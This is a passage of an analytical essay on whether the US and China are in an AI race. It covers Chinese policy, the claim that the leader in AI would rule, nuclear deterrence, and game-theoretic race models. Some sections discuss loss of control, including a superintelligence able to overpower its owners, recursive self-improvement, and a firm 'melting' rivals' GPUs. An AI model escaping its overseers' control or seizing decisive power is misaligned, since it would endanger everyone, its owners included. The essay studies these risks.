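Ding called the index a first estimate and warned against relying on the exact numbers. Counting phone users is a crude way to measure data, and the equal weights are arbitrary. Some figures were also going out of date. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's AI start-up funding rose from 11.3 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. Axios misread the index in *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*, treating a share of the world's chips, researchers and companies as a measure of quality. Ding made a milder claim to Axios, that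 "some of the rhetoric about China's AI advances has been overblown".

The index measures capacity, but a country can be well behind and still be racing. On intent, Ding partly agreed with those who saw a race. He wrote that the 2017 plan clearly showed an ambition to lead the world, and he found evidence that China used American AI strategy as a reference point for its own. Two professors who had advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. Ding suggested that China might look to American strategy because it saw AI partly as a two-country contest, or simply because the United States had the power to shape what China did.

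But Ding also found that China's effort was less unified than the race argument implies. Ministries, companies, laboratories and city governments each pursued their own interests. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council released its plan, and a national plan from 2016 had already ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks for emerging industries. He judged that the main immediate motive was economic.

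Kania and Ding disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Kania described what Chinese officers wanted, while Ding estimated what the country could do. Both thought China was behind in advanced research and short of experienced people. Together they describe an ambitious country that was watching the leader closely but was still far behind. Readers who cited only one of them could overlook either the PLA's plans or China's weaknesses.

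Chinese developers have since closed much of the gap. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI survey, puts the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7 per cent on Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Kania's warning that China might draw level now seems more plausible than it did when compared with Ding's table.

### Chinese policy in 2025 and 2026

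Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people who make the race argument have mostly meant a race to AGI. China's declared goals fit that version badly. The government's AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI across industries, much as the 2015 Internet+ initiative did with online services, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population.

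In its Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the Chinese government said it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The promise is cautious, and it may mean less in Chinese than in English, because the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses.

Beijing's handling of computing power is stronger evidence because it is harder to fake. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, and Transformer found no concerted attempt by the state to pool them. In their 2025 essay for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke likewise found no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

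The essay also points to 2024, when models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek matched the best Western ones. Beijing then put more effort into getting businesses to adopt AI, when a government racing to AGI could have funded a final push. It also kept supporting open-source models, which anyone can download, though a country hoping to keep a decisive technology to itself would have little reason to do so.

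The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said their companies want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. These companies' budgets are small by American standards. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. CIW reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. In Ding's figures for 2012 to 2016, the ratio was between six and seven to one.

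These comparisons leave out much of China's public money. Chinese governments invest in companies through "guidance funds", which private totals may miss. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also mentions a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics, roughly half of one year's private AI investment in the United States. The Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, announced the investment, so the money is more likely to finance many companies than a single project. It is a large commitment to AI, but weak evidence of a concentrated effort to reach AGI.

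Spending may also be a poor guide to ambition, because following is cheaper than leading. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese laboratories as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models, sometimes a little closer and sometimes further behind. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that distillation could not fully explain China's progress and that Chinese laboratories were making genuine innovations. These companies are clearly reacting to American ones, but a company that stays a few months behind might be content to follow or waiting for a chance to overtake.

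A shortage of chips makes China's intentions even harder to judge. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, lists limited access to advanced chips among the main weaknesses of China's AI industry. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories had too few chips and too little capital to commit everything to ever-larger models. China might have concentrated on adoption because its leaders prefer it, because they have no better option, or both. If the shortage is the main reason, China's policy could change once it can make or buy enough chips.

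China also may not win the contest it has chosen. In a later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argued that the country was weak at spreading new technology through its economy. He cited its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people.

### An American story or a hidden race

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods were probably inadequate to reach it. In a longer work, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim in that work that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting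 dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

This claim is narrower than his title suggests. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had written that race rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announced goal of global leadership. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also accepted that rivalry between the two countries was inevitable for now. They denied only that China was racing towards AGI, and the evidence up to 2025 supports them well on that point. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is among the best-known calls for an American race to superintelligence, treated China's effort as still to come, writing of what would follow "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes in the race to AGI".

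Other analysts see more ambition in Beijing. Williams (2025), in The Washington Quarterly, wrote that President Xi's determination was galvanising the party and the country to "outpace the United States in AI". Williams attributed broader aims to Xi than winning a technology contest, including economic growth, a secure place in the world economy, self-sufficiency in case of American restrictions, and the party's own resilience. A government could have all these aims and want to beat the United States without caring much about AGI.

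Chinese scholars also use the language of national rivalry. Huang (2025), in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, called the AI contest a trial of national strength. The website Sinification published a translation of his essay and gave it the heading "From 1 to 10, Not 0 to 1", which suggests winning by improving and spreading inventions rather than by making the first breakthrough. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, borrowed Mao's slogan about encircling the cities from the countryside and judged China's AI industry more resilient than America's. Both writers favour a different route from Silicon Valley's.

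Beijing could also be hiding its intentions. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China is not behaving as though it were racing, "at any rate in public". The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret, and a government seeking world power would be unlikely to say so in a published plan. But a secret programme to build AGI would need large data centres, a lot of electricity and chips that China has struggled to obtain, all of which are hard to conceal completely. The possibility of secrecy is a good reason to keep looking for these signs, but not finding them is not evidence that a programme exists.

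One sign of greater secrecy comes from *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, which cites reports that the authorities had warned Chinese AI leaders against travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information or that American officials might detain them. But Chinese companies were still giving away much of their best work. According to the 2025 essay in The Wire China, recent models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had set the global standard for open-source performance.

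China's aims could also change in response to American ones. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the race narrative spreads, it could push Beijing into a race it has not yet joined. The PLA studied the Third Offset closely, which shows that Chinese planners pay attention to what Washington announces.

Chinese involvement in AI safety has grown. In 2018 Ding found little Chinese involvement in international AI safety work. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed the open letter on autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that in February 2025 leading Chinese scientists and policy specialists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. At its launch, the association proposed international cooperation to prevent "substantial AI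 risks".

A government concerned about safety could still decide to race later. If it came to take superintelligence seriously, it would have more reason to want to get it first, but also more reason to fear building it at all. If Beijing did decide to race, it would probably have to concentrate its scarce chips in a few laboratories and stop them from releasing their best models publicly.

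## Whether the leader in AI would rule

Rivals' intentions matter much more if the leader in AI would gain power over everyone else. Putin said in 2017 that it would, but gave no reason at the time. People who repeat his sentence may mean either of two very different things.

In the weak version, countries that adopt AI early will grow richer and stronger than those that adopt it late. In the strong version, whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage over all rivals at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as an advantage sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz in a post on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis.

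The industrial revolution is good evidence for the weak version. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* takes its figures on Europe's rise from the historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. The figures show that India, like China, lost ground. In 1790 India was about as industrialised per person as Europe and produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures, but by 1900 its share had fallen to less than 2 per cent.

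The weak version can therefore have very large consequences. But these changes took more than a century, and no single country won. Britain industrialised first and ruled India, yet it could not dictate to Germany, which industrialised soon afterwards. Early adopters dominated countries that adopted late or not at all, but had much less power over one another. The United States and China are both adopting AI quickly, so they look more like Britain and Germany than like Britain and India.

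History offers little support for the strong version. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it neither stopped the Soviet Union from building its own nor forced it out of eastern Europe. Mateusz adds that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam and Afghanistan against far weaker opponents. An advocate of the strong version could answer that Washington was unwilling to spend the lives and money needed to win those wars, and that superintelligence might greatly reduce both. That is possible, but the AI would have to give its owner a greater advantage than any great power has had over another.

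### What the writers of 2017 argued

The best-known writers who quoted Putin in or soon after 2017 mostly argued for the weak version. Writing for CNN, Allen compared AI with aircraft and nuclear weapons, both of which several rival countries came to possess. Horowitz opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* with Putin's sentence, but the balance of power in the title requires more than one power. Kania wrote only about narrow AI. Musk's scenario of an AI starting a war came closest to the strong version, but he meant it as a warning.

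The difference matters because the race argument depends on the strong version. If the weak version is right, a country that falls behind loses some growth and military strength, and its government can weigh those losses against other dangers, such as accidents with poorly tested systems. If the strong version is right, coming second could mean permanent and total defeat, and a government might accept almost any other risk to avoid it. The evidence readers saw in 2017 mostly supported the weak version, though it appeared under a quotation that stated the strong one.

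American policy documents still mix leadership in AI with dominance. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the opening of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which describes a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan justifies the race with the much milder claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".

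### The AGI Manhattan Project

People in the AI industry made something close to the strong version of the claim to officials early on. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman warned them of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things," as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*.

According to the same account, Altman's deputy Greg Brockman proposed in 2017 that OpenAI should play governments, including those of China and Russia, against each other, for example by starting a bidding war for its technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country had to fund the company, because not doing so would be "kind of dangerous". OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit. The episode shows how useful the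 strong version can be to a seller, since a government that accepts it will buy the technology mainly out of fear that someone else will have it.

Mateusz writes that the strong version became prominent in 2024, and credits mainly two essays. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), who had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote his phrase for the result, an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United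 States without an equal.

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. A few months later, Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China.

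The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose criticism Mateusz summarises, pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The commission may also have chosen the wrong target, since the case for such an advantage is clearest for superintelligence that arrives suddenly. Katzke and Futerman note that AGI could instead spread gradually through economies, as industrial machinery did. A country might then benefit more from using it widely than from having it first, and its rivals could keep up.

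Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more modest proposal. In May 2026 the company estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It argued that Washington could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping chip smuggling, closing Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and preventing them from copying American models. If American companies then released a breakthrough in 2028, China would not match it until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, democracies could set the rules for advanced AI and negotiate with Beijing from a position of strength.

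Anthropic's best example of the value of such a lead is its own model Mythos Preview, which can find software weaknesses and combine them into an attack. The company gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months can clearly matter in this case, but it gives the leader time to repair or attack particular systems, which is much less than world domination. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that its proposals would hold back.

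The strong claim, that the leader in AI would rule, is still in circulation. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told OpenAI employees in 2026 about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. The ruler in that scenario would be a company, which would not necessarily do what its own government wanted.

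### Whether a lead would last

A country that leads for only a few months has little time to use its advantage. Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, law professors at the universities of Alabama and Utah, argue that AI leads tend to be short because knowledge about AI is "leaky". Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors could now see that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

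Companies can also copy one another's models through distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They conclude that racing ahead often helps competitors catch up, because the leader pays to find out what works and the others copy it.

Some advocates of a race agree that AI knowledge leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that American laboratories would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). He proposed much tighter security. But Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union, despite wartime secrecy.

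Leads in some technologies have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. Both depend on huge investments and on manufacturing skills that engineers cannot learn from published papers. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, paid access to models and researchers who change employers.

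Yet AI runs on chips, and chips are hard to copy. Anthropic bases its case for a durable lead on this. It cites an analysis that China's Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. A laboratory with more chips can also run more experiments and so find better methods. A rival that copies last year's methods would still have fewer chips to run them on.

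This is the best reply to the leak objection, but the chips leak too. Anthropic itself mentions that American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. Both support its call for stricter enforcement, but they also make a lead of 12 to 24 months an ambitious goal, and even that lead would be temporary.

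### Whether anyone could win

Arbel and Tokson's other main objection is that an AI race has no finish line. Unlike the space race, AI competition would continue after a country took the lead. To win a lasting victory in a military AI race, they argue, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted for good. If officials mean this when they talk about winning, they are proposing to attack or subjugate a country at peace, and they should say so.

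The economic race has no obvious end either. Arbel and Tokson note that companies often overtake one another in model rankings, and that users can switch to whichever model is cheaper or more convenient. They concede that some company might still find a way to keep its customers.

Anthropic agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage", but it still wants a lead. A government can benefit from being ahead in a contest that never ends, just as it can benefit from having a better navy. The objection therefore does not refute the weak version, but it is a serious problem for the strong version, whose advocates rarely explain how a leader would make its advantage permanent. Mateusz found that most of them only advise reaching powerful AI first, although Amodei was somewhat more specific.

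### Nuclear deterrence

To dominate China or Russia, a country would have to overcome their nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in the 2025 Perry World House collection that AGI, or even superintelligence, is very unlikely to make this possible. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7 per cent that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made the American economy many times larger, the United States could not safely invade North Korea.

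Fearon reasons that AI could end this situation only if it let its owner destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly every weapon the rival launched.

A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation on the real target. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its movements by tossing a coin. However intelligent the attacker was, it could not predict the tosses without information it lacks. An attack on the defender's communications might work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

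A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because states can deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate government could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance.

One possible reply is that superintelligence might do things nobody can foresee. Fearon compares arguments of this kind to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. But he argues that if AI could do anything, racing for it would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

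Fearon's conclusion has narrower limits that matter more in practice. Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than they protect its distant interests. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that an AI able to disable an enemy's military networks while protecting its own side's could greatly help conventional operations for a time. A leader in AI could therefore win some important conflicts without being able to rule its main rivals.

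Leaders may also misjudge what AI can do. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe. A government that believes the strong version may expect to lose its nuclear deterrent and attack first, even if Fearon is right that the deterrent is safe.

### Whether the winner would be in control

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, even for the country that is ahead.

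The leader would first have to avoid a war. If a rival can steal the leader's research, the lead disappears. If the rival cannot steal it, it may attack data centres and chip factories before the leader finishes, since it expects to be helpless afterwards. The rival might hold back if it thought it could still win, but it would think so only in a close race, and then the leader would not have the comfortable margin that advocates want for safety work.

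The leader might also lose control of the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it would be both more likely and more harmful if AI could give its owner a decisive advantage. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat its owner. A decisive advantage also probably requires very rapid improvement, because slow improvement would give rivals time to copy the AI or interfere. Researchers would then have little time to develop new methods of control, and their old methods might fail on a much more capable system.

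Even if the AI obeyed, it would obey a small group, perhaps the leaders of one company or one part of the government. That group would have a decisive advantage over its own country as well as foreign ones, and could carry out a coup. Many advocates want the United States to win in order to protect democracy, and a coup would defeat that purpose.

From these dangers Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with payoffs, where a higher number is better:

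| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 for each | 0 for the United States, 2 for China |
| **United States races** | 2 for the United States, 0 for China | 1 for each |

With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. Imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. But the result depends on the low value assigned to being the only government with superintelligence. If a government valued that at 12 rather than 2, racing would be its best choice whatever its rival did.

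Katzke and Futerman also describe how a government could decide to race while knowing the danger. It might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will race. A reliable agreement could change that decision by reducing the risk from China to below 10 per cent. Advocates of a race and their critics therefore disagree partly about how likely loss of control is and whether an agreement could work.

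Anthropic replies that a large lead would make AI safer. It argues that companies in a close race have less time to test their models, and that the United States would have more influence over Chinese safety practices if it were far ahead. This is plausible if the rival accepts being behind. But under the strong version's assumptions, a rival that is falling far behind has the most reason to attack.

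### If AI speeds up AI research

Advocates of the strong version often base their argument on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. AI models were already helping to build their successors by 2026, and Anthropic expected this to turn an advantage in chips into a durable lead in AI.

Faster research would make a short lead more valuable. If AI capability doubles every six months, a country that is twelve months ahead has AI four times as capable as its rival's. If AI shortens the doubling time to two months, the same lead becomes a 64-fold gap, and even the four months between o1 and R1 would become a fourfold gap. The leak objection is weaker in this case, particularly if the leader keeps its best models for its own research, because rivals cannot then train on those models' answers.

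Leaks would still matter, because a spy who copied a finished model would obtain the results of all that research at once. A rival could also start the same process a few months later, and if it improved at the same rate, the gap would stop growing. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement will keep accelerating, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and AI needs chips and electricity that take time to supply. Those limits would slow the leader too, but a rival with far fewer chips would probably improve more slowly, so the lead would not necessarily be brief.

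The lack of a finish line would remain a problem, since a country with much better AI would still have to decide whether to use it to stop its rivals from catching up. Fearon's argument also holds up fairly well. AI might take only a day to design a better way to track submarines, but people or robots would still have to build thousands of sensors and put them in the sea. His argument is weakest on timing, because a defender also needs time to build decoys and hide its weapons, and could have less warning than before.

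Fast self-improvement strengthens the objection about control. If capability doubled every two months, a laboratory with a twelve-month lead would have to understand and control six doublings before its rival caught up, compared with two at the slower rate.

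## How racing can make every developer less safe

A government can know that haste is dangerous and still hurry, because it cannot be sure that its rivals will hold back. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states often face this problem. No authority above them can enforce agreements, and one state's defences can threaten another, which is the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any country's coast and cut off its trade. Other governments had to plan for what the fleet could do, whatever Britain intended. Some AI has the same double use, such as models that find weaknesses in software, which can help to repair those weaknesses or to exploit them.

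Jervis compared the Stag Hunt with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so each hunter will cooperate as long as he trusts the rest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's best outcome is to cheat while the other cooperates, and in a single round he does better by cheating whatever the other does. The payoffs Katzke and Futerman gave for superintelligence form a Stag Hunt, but they become a Prisoner's Dilemma if each government prefers being the only one with superintelligence to mutual restraint.

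Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when a state that held back alone would suffer badly. A state that could survive its rival's cheating can wait and see. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents believed the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Its supporters thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain". Believing that the leader will gain a decisive advantage therefore makes the dilemma more severe, even if the belief is wrong.

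Jervis also quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes, in which only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did. Building looked wise either way, since it would bring Britain an advantage if Russia did nothing and prevent a disadvantage if Russia built. The author never mentioned the outcome in which neither built, and Jervis said this omission strongly biased the analysis. People who use the race frame for AI can make the same mistake if they compare an American lead only with a Chinese one.

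Competing is still sometimes the right choice. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argued that arming is a state's best policy when its circumstances require a build-up, even if that might provoke a war. In his account, races are dangerous when a state arms although its circumstances do not require it. Much depends on the rival's motives. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, wrote that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it, but that dealing with an insecure state raises the security dilemma. A government that misjudges why China is developing AI could therefore compete too little or too much.

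### A race between two teams

The security dilemma concerns the harm that rivals may do to one another. AI can also harm the country that builds it, and haste may make that more likely. In 2013, four years before the race narrative took hold in Washington, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this danger at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, appeared in the journal AI & Society in 2016.

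In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

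A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much the team minds the other side winning. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without giving the other team, the laggard, a reason to overtake it. Four steps give the answer:

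1. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by dropping its own safety level below s − d.
2. The laggard's AI would then work with a probability just under s − d, which is also its payoff from overtaking.
3. If it lets the leader win instead, its payoff is (1 − e) × s.
4. Overtaking pays only if s − d is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to at most d/e, or to 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The laggard's safety level is (1 − e) times the leader's. When d/e is no more than 1, this makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it took any more care. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

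| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in every row. Only the teams' feelings about losing differ, and that difference changes the chance of disaster from 80 per cent to zero. At full enmity, the team that is behind takes no precautions because it has nothing to lose.

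The race argument treats falling behind as the main danger, which amounts to claiming that enmity is high. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who found losing unacceptable might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI. The three compared this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

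### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When all abilities are public, this is because more competitors leave the leader with a smaller margin. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of that maximum with two teams and a sixth with five. The real number of developers is larger than five. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, although most were probably never close to the front.

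Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. They compared three cases, in which teams know nobody's ability, only their own, or everyone's. The next table applies their formulas to abilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the largest possible gap in ability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's ability known | Only own ability known | All abilities known |
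|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's ability, including their own. Such a team may already be well ahead, in which case it would gain nothing by cutting corners. When teams know only their own abilities, the weak ones take risks to make up for their weakness. When they know everyone's abilities, two closely matched teams push each other towards the lowest level of safety.

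Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own abilities, more competitors can make the race safer if ability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With abilities between 0 and 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five. Openness can also make the race safer when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a great deal. With two teams, an enmity of 0.25 and abilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 73 per cent if each team knows only its own ability, but 42 per cent if both abilities are public.

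In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their own resources but had no idea how hard it would be to build a powerful AI. Developers in 2026 know much more, because they can compare their models in public rankings, where the best American and Chinese models are close together. If the 2013 model is a fair guide, knowing this much about close rivals is one of the more dangerous positions to be in. Secrecy is a poor remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, it makes trust harder to build. They preferred measures that reduce enmity, such as sharing discoveries or merging rival teams into joint projects.

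### What later models change

The percentages in these tables follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts about AI. The race has a definite end and a single winner, which is always the team with the highest score. Each unit of safety a team adds reduces its speed by one unit, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Each assumption is open to doubt, and later researchers have relaxed several of them.

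*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. When decisiveness is extremely high, the results match d/e for the leader. When it is low, cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, so both teams take more care.

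Luck also affects whether public knowledge of teams' abilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6, the value at which a team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 77 per cent of the time. Below that value, public knowledge is safer, because a team that can see it is far behind stops taking risks.

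Emery-Xu and colleagues then changed the model so that the losing team could also cause a disaster, as could happen if both teams tested dangerous systems during the race. This makes the race riskier, because each team gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and leaves more of the work of preventing a disaster to the other. The change makes the model more realistic for AI, since laboratories release many systems before anyone could be said to have won. The researchers also found that if one government is less concerned about a disaster than the other, the more careful government lowers its own safety level in response.

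Their historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. They point out that physicists published important results on nuclear fission until about 1940, when a bomb still seemed distant and estimates of the uranium it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As success seemed more certain, American scientists became more secretive and took more risks. This fits the claim about decisiveness, but the Second World War began in the same period, so rising enmity could explain the change just as well.

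They also keep the assumption that the prize is very large. They quote Putin's sentence about the ruler of the world to show that the winner of a technology race may gain power suddenly. If leading in AI brings only the gradual gains of an early adopter, enmity is lower and teams have less reason to take risks.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models a race in which a state can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better, while the laggard may catch up in the meantime. In this model, a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a close one. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it does not yet understand. Catching up would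 make it more careful, because it could then compete without taking such large risks.

In the same model, safety research can increase the danger. Suppose a government refuses to deploy a weapon while the chance of disaster is 25 per cent but would deploy it at 15 per cent. If engineers reduce the risk to 15 per cent, the government deploys the weapon, and the actual chance of disaster rises from zero to 15 per cent. Economists call this risk compensation. It matters only where states are still holding back their riskiest technologies. If they would deploy a weapon anyway, making it safer reduces the danger.

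These models disagree about whether a close race is worse and whether openness helps, but they agree that more enmity never makes a race safer and usually makes it more dangerous.

### Whether rushing pays at all

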